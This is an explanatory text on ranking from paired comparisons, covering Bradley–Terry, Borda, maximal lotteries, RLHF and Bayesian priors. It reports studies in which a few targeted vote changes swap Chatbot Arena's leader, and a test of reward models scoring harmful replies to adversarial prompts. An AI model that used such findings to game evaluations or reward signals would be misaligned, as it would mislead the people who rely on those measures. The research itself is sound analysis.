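When only some pairs have votes, you can use the triads in which all three pairs have votes. If a random 40 percent of pairs among 500 items have votes, only 6.4 percent of triads are complete, but that is about 1.3 million triads.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a judge can be coherent and still unreliable. A program that shuffles the items and then answers every comparison from that order never contradicts itself, but it gives a new ranking each time it runs. They also ran each judge twice and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

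Three small language models, with seven or eight billion parameters, compared households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis and, separately, patients arriving at an emergency department. The coefficient of consistency was mostly between 0.8 and 0.93, and the model with the most coherent answers was never the one with the most repeatable ranking. On 698 families, Llama scored 0.87 for consistency and 0.88 for agreement between runs, while Qwen scored 0.79 and 0.93. About 3 percent of Llama's triads were circular, against 5 percent of Qwen's.

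Pokharel and colleagues cite several studies that also found circular preferences common in language-model judges, particularly weaker ones, and one by Xu and colleagues that found them more often when the items were close in quality. Language models are also sensitive to which item comes first, tend to favour longer answers, and sometimes favour their own. Counting circular triads doesn't reveal these biases when they are consistent, because a judge that always picks the longer text, for example, never produces a cycle.

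Pokharel and colleagues recommend starting by comparing every pair among about 30 items, which takes 435 comparisons. If ζ is high but repeated runs disagree, the remedy is more comparisons. If ζ is low, they argue that no amount of extra data will help. This is true if the judge gives the same circular answers every time, but random errors in comparing similar items also create circular triads, and repeated votes on the same pairs average those errors out. Asking some of the questions twice would show which of these is the cause.

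They also compared Bradley–Terry, Rank Centrality and the Borda count on simulated votes about 50 items. The three were almost equally accurate at each level of ζ, which suggests that the quality of the judgements matters much more than the method. But the simulation's design made this result more likely. They drew the votes from a Bradley–Terry model and compared every pair once. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry and Borda always give the same order, so only Rank Centrality could have produced a different one.

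Their conclusion that the language models' errors don't follow Bradley–Terry is also doubtful. In their simulated data, circular triads became rarer as the number of items grew, but in the models' answers the rate stayed constant. However, they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets of the full set, and a random subset has the same rate of circular triads on average as the full set, for any judge.

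### How few votes can change a leaderboard

In the consistent table, A won 22 votes and B won 15. If four of A's wins over B had gone the other way, B would lead by 19 to 18, so reversing 9 percent of the 45 votes changes the winner. Large leaderboards can be much more sensitive than this.

The best-studied one is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which doesn't tell voters which AI models they are comparing. According to its *FAQ*, Arena turns the votes into ratings with Bradley–Terry. In the announcement of its ranking software, LMArena describes an extension that adjusts for the style of the answers, a reweighting step for models with fewer votes, and confidence intervals computed from a formula instead of by repeated resampling.

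Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the lower end of its own. For example, if three models have intervals of 1480–1500, 1470–1490 and 1440–1465, the first two could each be first or second, and the third can only be third.

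Huang and colleagues found that removing a small number of votes could change which models rank at the top. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended this analysis to adding and reversing votes. They estimated how much each vote changes the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes first, and refitted the scores to confirm the result. The table shows how many vote changes it took to replace the leader.

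| Data | Votes or games | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| Professional basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

The true minimum could be lower, because the search picks votes one by one and doesn't try every combination. Removing votes at random had almost no effect on the overall order.

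Reversing three of the 57,477 votes can change the leader mainly because the top two models were nearly tied. If two equal models split 2,000 votes, chance alone moves each total by about 22 votes, so a lead that three reversals can overturn isn't reliable. Changing the leader in MT-Bench took more changes despite its much smaller dataset, probably because its leader was further ahead.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, looking for changes that would put the lower of two neighbouring models so far ahead that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, this took 19 removals or 12 reversals, while swapping their order took two removals or one reversal. The stricter result is more worrying than a simple swap, since a dozen targeted changes could make a false difference look well established. An outsider can't reverse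 other people's votes but can add new ones. That took at least 26 votes here, and the outsider would first have to work out which anonymous models they were judging.

Removing a whole model can have a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6 percent of the votes, 28 others changed places, one by ten ranks. If Bradley–Terry described the votes exactly, removing a model would make the other scores less precise but wouldn't push them in any particular direction. Large movements therefore suggest that the scores are very close together, Bradley–Terry fits the votes badly, or both.

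### Who gets to compete, and how often

A leaderboard can also mislead when every vote is genuine. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models. Most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete there. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

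This inflates scores because each estimate includes some random error, and the highest of several estimates is usually one that chance has raised. If the estimates have a standard error of 10 points, the higher-scoring of two identical models will be rated about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. The 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. Still, a ranking without intervals would have put identical models several places apart.

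*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena disagree about how much private testing raises a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. Those gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points respectively, so they depend heavily on assumptions about the variants. Arena made a similar objection and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation for 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone.

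But companies test models that really differ, and the best of 27 may well be better than a rival's only entry. Arena considers such testing a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That is a reasonable defence of the published score, as long as the score includes enough votes cast after the choice, but it doesn't settle whether the competition is fair. Arena says that any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024, but Singh and colleagues found no academic lab doing so in early 2025. For companies that had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena promised to label the score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

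Models also appear at very different rates. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30 percent. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34 percent of the contests, while one smaller company's models never exceeded 3.3 percent. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Extra votes make a model's score more precise, and when the Bradley–Terry model fits badly, the choice of which pairs to show can also change the ranking.

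Companies also receive the users' questions and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. The version with no Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons against a fixed rival on 500 Arena-style questions. The version whose training mix was 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent, but scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. As Arena pointed out, a language model judged the comparisons, so the size of the gain with human voters is unknown.

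Retiring models causes another problem when the questions change over time. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, four models competed first mainly on one type of question and later mainly on another. Withdrawing one halfway changed the final order of all four, because its old results still affected the fit but didn't reflect the newer questions. A site could reduce this problem by giving old votes less weight, keeping a few older models in the contest, or fitting separate scores for each type of question.

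## Which voting rule a Bradley–Terry ranking follows

A Bradley–Terry fit turns conflicting judgements into a single ranking, so it acts as a voting rule even when the person running it only wants to estimate quality. If every pair has the same number of votes, that rule is the Borda count.

### Why the order matches total wins

At the best fit, each item's expected wins equal its observed wins. Suppose every pair has n votes, and define

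f(p) = Σⱼ n p / (p + pⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the items. For item i, this sum includes one extra term, i against itself, which equals n/2. The condition for the best fit is therefore

f(pᵢ) = Wᵢ + n/2.

Every term in f increases with p, so f does too. An item with more total wins therefore has a greater strength, and two items with equal wins have equal strengths.

The proof requires every pair to have the same number of votes because it uses the same function f for every item. Otherwise, each item has its own function, and an item can collect more wins just by being compared more often. Halpern, Micha and colleagues give a similar proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) and trace the underlying equation to Zermelo.

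### When judges differ in ways the data don't record

The result drew new attention because companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model (a function that scores any answer) to those choices. Developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. The reward model usually has no information about who made each choice.

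Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for such missing information, which could be a judge's identity, mood or instructions. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count whatever the hidden context is, given unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate score for every answer.

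One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20 percent of users with low incomes and minus 1 point to everyone else. Including it would raise the average by 1.2 points, but it would lose the vote by 80 to 20.

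The Borda count averages each item's percentile rank across judges and ignores how far apart the items are in value. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the resulting order still matches average utility if the hidden differences are random and similar for every item. In general, though, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Ignoring the strength of preferences can be useful because it stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the result.

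Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on HH-RLHF, where some judges had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They used prompts meant to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully, and measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgements, 4 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements, and 25 percent for one trained on both. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because these models compute scores from text instead of fitting a separate score to each answer, but the result shows how mixing two criteria can produce a compromise that nobody chose.

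The Borda count tends to favour items that most people find acceptable over items that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that this rewards blandness. Whether that is a fault depends on the decision. A city choosing one design for a public square may want the broadly acceptable option, while a publisher choosing twenty novels probably doesn't.

### Adding a near-copy can change the winner

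Suppose two voters rank three items in the order R, G, B and five rank them B, R, G. Everyone prefers R to G, while B beats both R and G by 5 to 2. B has 10 wins in total, R has 9 and G has 2, so B comes first.

Adding G′, a near-copy of G that everyone ranks just below it, gives R seven more wins and B five more, so R leads by 16 to 15. B still beats every other item by 5 to 2, and nobody has changed their mind about R and B. Yet B's chance of beating R under the Bradley–Terry model falls from 56 to 45 percent. Each further copy of G would widen R's lead by two wins.

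Near-copies are common when a language model writes the items, because it often gives the same answer in different words. People can also use them to manipulate the result. R's supporters could submit more versions of G, and B's supporters could respond by falsely ranking R last. If all five did so, B would beat G by 15 to 14, with R far behind.

Voting theorists call a rule *independent of clones* if adding copies of an item can't change the result in this way. According to *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (2009), Thomas Zavist and Nicolaus Tideman introduced the requirement in 1986–87, along with ranked pairs, a rule that meets it. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, the resulting ranking is B, R, G, G′.

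Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, keep the Bradley–Terry model but give less weight to items that resemble others. They represent each item as a point in a space of possible items, and its weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other item. Each vote between two items counts in proportion to the product of their weights. If G and G′ split the weight that G had alone, B again leads R by 10 to 9.

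Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also simulated judges who cared about food, art or romance. With the ordinary fit, romance scored highest at first, but art scored highest after they added near-copies. The weighted fit gave about the same scores before and after. They built the example to show the problem, so we can't infer from it how often near-copies matter in practice.

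The weights depend on how one measures similarity, and people can disagree about that. For example, two policy proposals might differ by only one word, but that word might change who pays. Weighting also doesn't change Borda's other properties. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), two people rank R, G, B and three rank B, R, G. R wins with 7 pairwise votes to B's 6, even though three of the five people put B first. There are no copies here, so equal weights are reasonable and R still wins.

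### Counting some pairs more often

The choice of pairs can also change the ranking. In the cyclic table, A comes first with twice B's strength. Suppose ten times as many judges compare A with B and split in the same proportion, so the votes are 70 to 80 instead of 7 to 8. The other two pairs keep their 15 votes each. B's fitted strength is now about 3 percent greater than A's, so B comes first.

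The same change has no effect on the consistent table, because strengths of 4:2:1 match every pair exactly. Extra votes in the same proportions matter only when the scores can't match every pair. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a case in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. To match these results, each score gap around the loop would have to be ln 2, for a total of 3 ln 2, but score gaps around a loop always add up to zero. The scores therefore can't match all three pairs, and the fit is closest on the pairs with the most votes.

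Near-copies and uneven sampling are closely related, because copying an item many times is equivalent to drawing it for comparison more often (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025, *Distortion of AI Alignment*).

One remedy is to fit the model to each pair's vote shares, giving every pair the same weight. This restores the order A, B, C. But a pair with three votes then counts as much as a pair with 3,000, which makes the scores less precise. Reweighting also can't correct for pairs that nobody compared. If the set of items is small enough, planning to collect the same number of votes for every pair is better.

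### Does a single judge per pair restore majority rule?

The Borda count can rank a Condorcet winner below another item, as it does with R and B. But *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2025) argues that RLHF respects majorities under realistic conditions. The paper assumes that at most one judge labels each comparison, so every pair's result is 0 or 1. Under this assumption, the reward model gives the highest score to any answer that beats all the others. The assumption also ensures pairwise majority consistency, and it allows cycles in the preferences.

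When every pair has exactly one vote, for example, an item that wins all its contests has the largest possible total, so it comes first. If the votes form a complete ranking of four items, the totals are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the Borda order matches that ranking.

However, one person now decides each pair, and that person may not agree with most people. Five of the seven voters who compared R, G and B prefer B to both other items. If we draw one of the seven at random to answer each question, B wins both its contests with probability 5/7 × 5/7, or only 51 percent. R wins both of its contests 29 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent of the time the three votes form a cycle.

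More items make this worse. With 100 near-copies of G, R beats all of them while B beats about 71. R would almost certainly finish above B, because the averaging that made the Borda count favour R now happens across opponents instead of voters. The result is therefore correct about the recorded labels, but it is weak evidence about the population the judges came from.

When several judges compare each pair, developers can replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fit then follows Copeland's rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first but gives a three-way tie on the cyclic table.

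### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery gives each item a probability of being chosen, such that no other lottery would beat it on average. It is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each name an item, and the player whose item gets more votes wins the difference. On the R, G, B votes, a player who names B never loses, so B gets probability 1, with or without the near-copy. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

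On the cyclic table, the players have to mix their choices. In a cycle of three items, each item's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 1 for B over A, 1 for C over B and 15 for A over C, so B gets 15/17 and A and C get 1/17 each. B's probability is high because only C beats it, and a player who names C risks losing by 15 to A.

This result is strange because A won 22 of its 30 votes and no judge preferred C to A, yet A gets no more probability than C. The lottery is also unstable. If one judge switched from B to A, A would beat B by 8 to 7 and A's probability would rise from 6 percent to 100 percent.

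| Votes | Bradley–Terry winner | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two voters R, G, B; five voters B, R, G | B | B |
| The same with near-copy G′ | R | B |
| Cyclic table | A | B 88%, A 6%, C 6% |
| Cyclic table, A–B counted ten times | B | B 88%, A 6%, C 6% |
| Cyclic table, one A–B vote switched to A | A | A |

An item's probability can even rise when it loses votes. If one judge switched from A to C, A would beat C by only 14 to 1, but A's probability would rise from 1/17 to 1/15. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure, called non-monotonicity, among the drawbacks of maximal lotteries.

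Adding exact copies of an item doesn't change how the lottery divides probability between the group of copies and the other items, but adding near-copies can, as Halpern and colleagues warn. Suppose A and C in the cyclic table are the same essay, except that C has a misspelt title. With only B and C, C wins 8 to 7 and gets all the probability. Adding A, the corrected copy, raises B's probability from 0 to 88 percent.

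Munos and colleagues brought this approach to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Instead of scoring each answer, they use a model that predicts how often people would prefer one answer to another. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative would beat more than half the time. In practice, developers get close to it by training the chatbot against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this approximates a maximal lottery.

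Some proponents of maximal lotteries see the randomness as an advantage when opinion is evenly divided. If three people's rankings form a Condorcet cycle, the Borda scores are equal, and accidents of training could push a chatbot towards one answer. A maximal lottery would give each answer a third of the time. That makes sense for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, but less so for a committee with one grant to award. A maximal lottery also doesn't rank the items it never chooses.

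### Giving each group its share

When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery gives it all the probability, even if 49 percent of people prefer another answer. Kim and colleagues instead want each item's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Picking one person at random and using their first choice would do this exactly, but requires knowing people's first choices.

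A win table doesn't always show how many voters rank each option first. Every pair is tied if half the voters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, and also if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the voters in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the votes, and choose probabilities close to them. Sometimes the votes determine the shares exactly. An item's share of first choices can't exceed its share of the votes in any of its contests, so for the seven voters it is at most 2/7 for R, 0 for G and 5/7 for B. These limits add up to 1, so they must be the actual shares. A proportional lottery would choose B with probability 5/7 and R with probability 2/7, and adding G′ wouldn't change these probabilities.

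This also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. But it makes choosing a Condorcet winner less likely, and Kim and colleagues include a setting that balances the two aims. Their measure counts only first choices, so it gives no weight to a compromise that everyone ranks second.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Gölz and colleagues compare these rules by their *distortion*. Suppose each person values every item between 0 and 1, and picks x over y with probability

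1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))),

where u is that person's utility and β measures how reliably votes reflect it. If β is 5, people choose correctly 62 percent of the time when the gap in utility is 0.1, and over 99 percent of the time when it is 1. The distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the rule chooses, given unlimited votes and the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means that people may get only a third of what they could have had.

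No rule that uses only the votes can guarantee a distortion of 1. Suppose β is 5, a fifth of people value item x at 1 and everything else at 0, and the rest value x at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The average utility is 0.2 for x and 0.08 for each other item, but x wins almost exactly half the votes against each of them. This happens because the minority cares ten times as much but votes only somewhat more consistently. The votes therefore don't reveal that x's average utility is 2.5 times as high.

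If each person votes once and there are many items, Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

d = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

When β is 5, d is about 2.5. Maximal lotteries achieve this limit exactly. The Borda count's distortion is always greater than d but at most d², which is about 6.4 when β is 5. For large β, the Borda count's distortion is at least about β, which is about twice the limit.

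The gap grows when the rule's choice of answers is restricted. Developers usually keep a trained chatbot close to the original model, so it may be unable to give the best answer often. Suppose that β is still 5 and that 97.5 percent of people value answer a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the rest value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Against c, a wins 3.0 percent of votes and b wins 3.1 percent. If judges compare each of them with c a thousand times as often as with each other, Bradley–Terry scores b slightly above a, even though 71 percent of direct votes favour a. If the chatbot can rarely give c, training then favours b over a, although b's average utility is 0.025 and a's is 0.195.

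In such cases, Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded. Nash learning's guarantee stays at d in both cases. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena's uneven sampling of models.

These are worst cases, and the populations that produce them are contrived. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when judges compare answers sampled from the original model, a condition that would rule out the example with c. Distortion also assumes that people's utilities can be compared and that the average is what matters. Someone who thinks a majority should prevail even when it cares less than the minority would reject this standard.

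Better data could also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, asking each person two questions and linking their answers reveals what kinds of voters there are and how common each kind is. One could then aim for a fairer distribution of utility as well as a high average. Recording who cast each vote takes little effort and keeps this option open.

### The case for Borda

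The Borda count uses every vote on every pair, so small errors tend to average out. Suppose 15 new judges voted on each pair in the cyclic table, each choosing an item with probability equal to its current vote share in that pair. The Borda count would put A above B about 93 percent of the time. The majority for B over A would reappear only 60 percent of the time, so a rule that relies on it could easily give a different result. This averaging also helps when a model predicts some of the votes, provided its errors don't all favour the same items.

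The Borda count is also simple enough to check by hand, and an item can't lose by gaining a vote. It satisfies Pareto optimality too, but a Bradley–Terry fit can lose this property when it has to compute scores from the items' features, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

Votes against a third item are useful evidence when the aim is to estimate quality, as in the Peter and Paul example. But the best rule for that aim depends on the kind of errors judges make. If they are equally likely to get any pair wrong, the Kemeny ranking is the most probable.

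Total wins are less useful when many pairs have no votes. Fang and colleagues describe counting methods as fast and robust, but note that these methods ignore indirect comparisons. An item that wins eight of ten votes against weak opponents gets the same total as one that wins eight of ten against strong opponents. Bradley–Terry uses the opponents' results to distinguish the two items, which is a good reason to fit the model when comparisons are incomplete.

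## Updating a probability distribution over scores

When many pairs have no votes, one item's score may rest on hundreds of votes and another's on a single vote, but a best fit gives each item just one number, without showing how uncertain it is. Bayesian updating usually keeps the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance of each vote but replaces the best fit with a probability distribution over all possible sets of scores. The prior is that distribution before the votes, and the posterior is the distribution after them.

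### The posterior and its peak

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

P(s | votes) ∝ L(s) × P(s),

where s stands for all the scores together. A common prior treats the scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Taking logarithms gives

ln P(s | votes) = ln L(s) − Σ sᵢ² / (2σ²) + constant.

The peak of the posterior is therefore a maximum-likelihood fit with a penalty on large scores. Differentiating and setting the result to zero gives a simple condition for each item:

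sᵢ = σ² × (observed wins − expected wins).

Without a prior, expected wins equal observed wins at the peak. With a prior, an item gets a high score only if it won more often than that score predicts. On the consistent table, a prior with variance 1 moves the peak from 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C to 0.62, 0 and −0.62. At these new scores, A's expected number of wins is 21.38, which is 0.62 fewer than the 22 it won.

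If every pair has the same number of votes, the prior shrinks the scores but keeps them in Borda order.

The quickest way to get probabilities from the posterior is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at that peak. Under this approximation, A's lead over B has a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the probability that A is better than B is about 0.92. The probability of being the best of the three is also about 0.92 for A, 0.07 for B and less than 0.01 for C. The full order A, B, C has a probability of about 0.85.

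The posterior provides probabilities like these, though they depend on the prior. A confidence interval doesn't, because it describes how a procedure behaves over repeated samples. The 92 percent probability that A's score is higher than B's is easy to confuse with the chance that the next judge will pick A over B, which is only about 65 percent. With more votes, the probability that A's score is higher would move towards 0 or 100 percent, while the chance that the next judge picks A would settle at the share of judges who prefer A.

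### An item with a single vote

Suppose a fourth item, D, has only one vote, which is a win over C. D has never lost, so Ford's condition fails and D's maximum-likelihood score is infinite. With the normal prior and C held at −0.62, D's posterior peaks near 0.29. Its standard deviation is about 0.91, only slightly below the prior's 1, because one vote carries little information.

If all four scores can move, D's peak is 0.27, and C drops to −0.73. A and B each drop by 0.08, although neither was in the new vote, because earlier votes tied their scores to C's. D now ranks second, behind A at 0.54. But D has about a 40 percent chance of being better than A, and A's chance of being the best item has fallen from 92 percent to about 57 percent. A ranking alone would not show this uncertainty. Someone who has to pick a winner would do well to collect more votes on D first.

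### Choosing a prior

In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) proposes four requirements for the prior, with sports ratings in mind. Swapping two teams' labels should make no difference. Swapping wins and losses throughout should only invert the scores. The prior should be proper, meaning that its total probability is 1. Adding a team that hasn't played anyone shouldn't change what the prior implies about the other teams.

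| Prior | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|
| Flat over all scores | Total probability of 1 |
| Maximum entropy, starting from a flat measure over win probabilities | Unaffected by teams that haven't played |
| Jeffreys prior, based on the information in the votes | Unaffected by teams that haven't played |
| Dirichlet distribution over strengths that add up to 1 | Symmetry between winning and losing |
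| Independent normal distributions over scores | None |
| Independent symmetrical logistic distributions over scores | None |

Some of these failures are small. Under the Jeffreys prior, two teams have a 25 percent chance of splitting their first two games if they are the only teams. Whelan calculates that adding a third team that plays no games lowers this to about 22 percent. The effect is strange, but a few votes would outweigh it.

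The Dirichlet prior gives more weight to some patterns of scores than others, even when it is uniform over strengths. Suppose it spreads probability evenly over all sets of three strengths adding up to 1. In terms of score differences, an item ten times weaker than two equal rivals is then almost twice as plausible as an item ten times stronger than them. There is generally no reason to expect this asymmetry among essays or chess players.

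The logistic prior has the same effect as adding η wins and η losses for every item against an imaginary opponent with strength 1, so any program that computes a maximum-likelihood fit can use it. With η = 1, which corresponds to a prior variance of about 3.3, D's score is 0.49.

The requirement about labels is the same as neutrality, and it rules out using prior knowledge about particular items. Whelan considers using it unfair in a rating system. That's reasonable for a league table or a grant competition, but someone who only wants to predict next week's results should also use last year's ratings.

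None of the four requirements determines the variance, which often matters more than the shape. The table shows how the variance affects the running example, with C's score held at the peak of its distribution when calculating D's.

| Standard deviation of the normal prior | A's score | Chance that A is better than B | D's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 92% | 0.29 |
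| 2 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.77 |
| No prior | 0.69 | 93% | infinite |

The prior hardly affects the comparison between A and B, because 45 votes inform that comparison, but it strongly affects D's rank. With a prior standard deviation of 2, D ranks above A because of one win over the weakest item.

A hierarchical model treats the prior's standard deviation as another unknown and estimates it from the votes. Carpenter (2018), in *The Bradley-Terry Model of Ranking via Paired Comparisons*, simulated 2,500 matches between 50 players whose abilities had a standard deviation of about 1. The hierarchical model estimated that standard deviation at 1.14, with a 90 percent interval from 0.95 to 1.36. This works because fifty players give some idea of how widely abilities vary, but three essays are too few, so a small panel has to choose the standard deviation by judgement and should check whether a different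 choice changes the winner.

Carpenter found that Bayesian and maximum-likelihood estimates were very similar when there were about 100 matches per player. Priors matter more when data are scarce. Phelan and Whelan (2018), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley–Terry for applications in Major League Baseball*, report that their Bayesian methods outperformed maximum likelihood at ranking teams and predicting games.

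### What a normal prior guarantees

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare videos to decide which ones its recommender should promote. Instead of just picking a winner, they can say how strongly they prefer one video, on a scale with 21 positions. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extend the model to such answers. If r is the answer, from −1 for a clear win for b to 1 for a clear win for a, its probability is proportional to

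f(r) × e^(r(sₐ − s_b)).

The function f describes how people would answer if the two items were equally good. If they would answer −1 half the time and 1 the other half, the model is ordinary Bradley–Terry, with scores on half the usual scale. Tournesol uses a uniform f, so every answer between −1 and 1 is equally likely for equally good items. A score gap of 1 then gives an average answer of 0.31, and a gap of 3 gives 0.67.

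With a normal prior, every model in this family has a posterior with a single peak, which standard software can find quickly. An item's score always rises when one of its comparisons becomes more favourable and the rest stay the same. If answers have a maximum size, there is a limit to how much changing, adding or removing one comparison can move the scores. When answers run from −1 to 1, the Euclidean distance between the old and new score vectors is at most 4√2 σ².

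The last guarantee matters for a public website, where people misclick and some try to cheat. Halving the prior variance halves the limit, and without a prior there is no limit. The guarantee also fails if people can enter answers of any size, because one very large number could then dominate the fit.

But the limit is loose. With a variance of 1, it is about 5.7, which is more than the difference in score between a very good video and a very bad one. It also applies to scores, not ranks, so it wouldn't prevent a few votes from swapping two nearly tied leaders, as happened on Chatbot Arena.

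### Computing the posterior

The Laplace approximation only requires finding the posterior's peak and inverting one matrix, so it's fast even for thousands of items. It's less accurate when the posterior is lopsided, as it is for an unbeaten item with few votes and a wide prior. With a prior standard deviation of 1, D's posterior has its peak at 0.29 and its mean at 0.31, which is close enough. With a standard deviation of 2, the peak is at 0.77 but the mean is nearly 1.

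Sampling avoids this problem by drawing thousands of sets of scores from the posterior itself. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) gives a simple method that treats each vote as a race. The finishing time of an item with strength p is random and follows an exponential distribution with rate p. The chance that i finishes before j is then pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), as in Bradley–Terry.

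Nobody observes the finishing times, but if we knew the total winning time for each pair, the posterior for every strength would be a gamma distribution, which is easy to sample. So the program alternates between two steps:

1. For each pair with votes, draw a total winning time Zᵢⱼ from Gamma(nᵢⱼ, pᵢ + pⱼ).
2. For each item, draw a new strength pᵢ from Gamma(a + Wᵢ, b + Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ).

The first number in each bracket is the shape of the gamma distribution and the second is its rate, so the mean is the first divided by the second. The numbers a and b define the prior. If a, b and all the starting strengths are 1, each winning time on the consistent table averages 15/2 = 7.5. If the drawn times equal that average, A's next strength comes from a gamma distribution with shape 23 and rate 16, whose mean is about 1.44. After many rounds, with the early ones discarded, the draws represent the posterior.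 A's chance of being best is the share of these draws in which A has the highest strength.

Replacing the random draws with a calculation of the most probable strengths gives

new pᵢ = (a − 1 + Wᵢ) / (b + Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]).

With a = 1 and b = 0, this is Zermelo's method. The location of the peak depends on whether the program works with strengths or their logarithms, because taking logarithms changes the shape of a probability density. Probabilities, such as A's chance of being best, are the same on either scale.

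Caron and Doucet chose a gamma prior because it makes both steps easy. However, it implies a Dirichlet distribution over the strengths once they are scaled to add up to 1, which breaks Whelan's requirement of symmetry between winning and losing. Pólya–Gamma augmentation, a similar technique from 2013, works with normal priors. General-purpose software such as Stan, which Carpenter used, can handle almost any prior, though usually more slowly.

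### Updating after each vote

The posterior after one vote can serve as the prior for the next. If the calculation is exact, the result is the same whether the votes arrive one at a time or all at once, and in any order. But exact calculation after every vote is slow, so live rating systems use approximations.

The best known is the Elo system from chess. Each player has a rating R, and after each game

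new Rᵢ = Rᵢ + K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)), which is Bradley–Terry with one unit of score equal to about 174 rating points. If a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1400, the expected result is 0.76. With K = 24, the favourite gains 5.8 points for a win and loses 18.2 for a defeat, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

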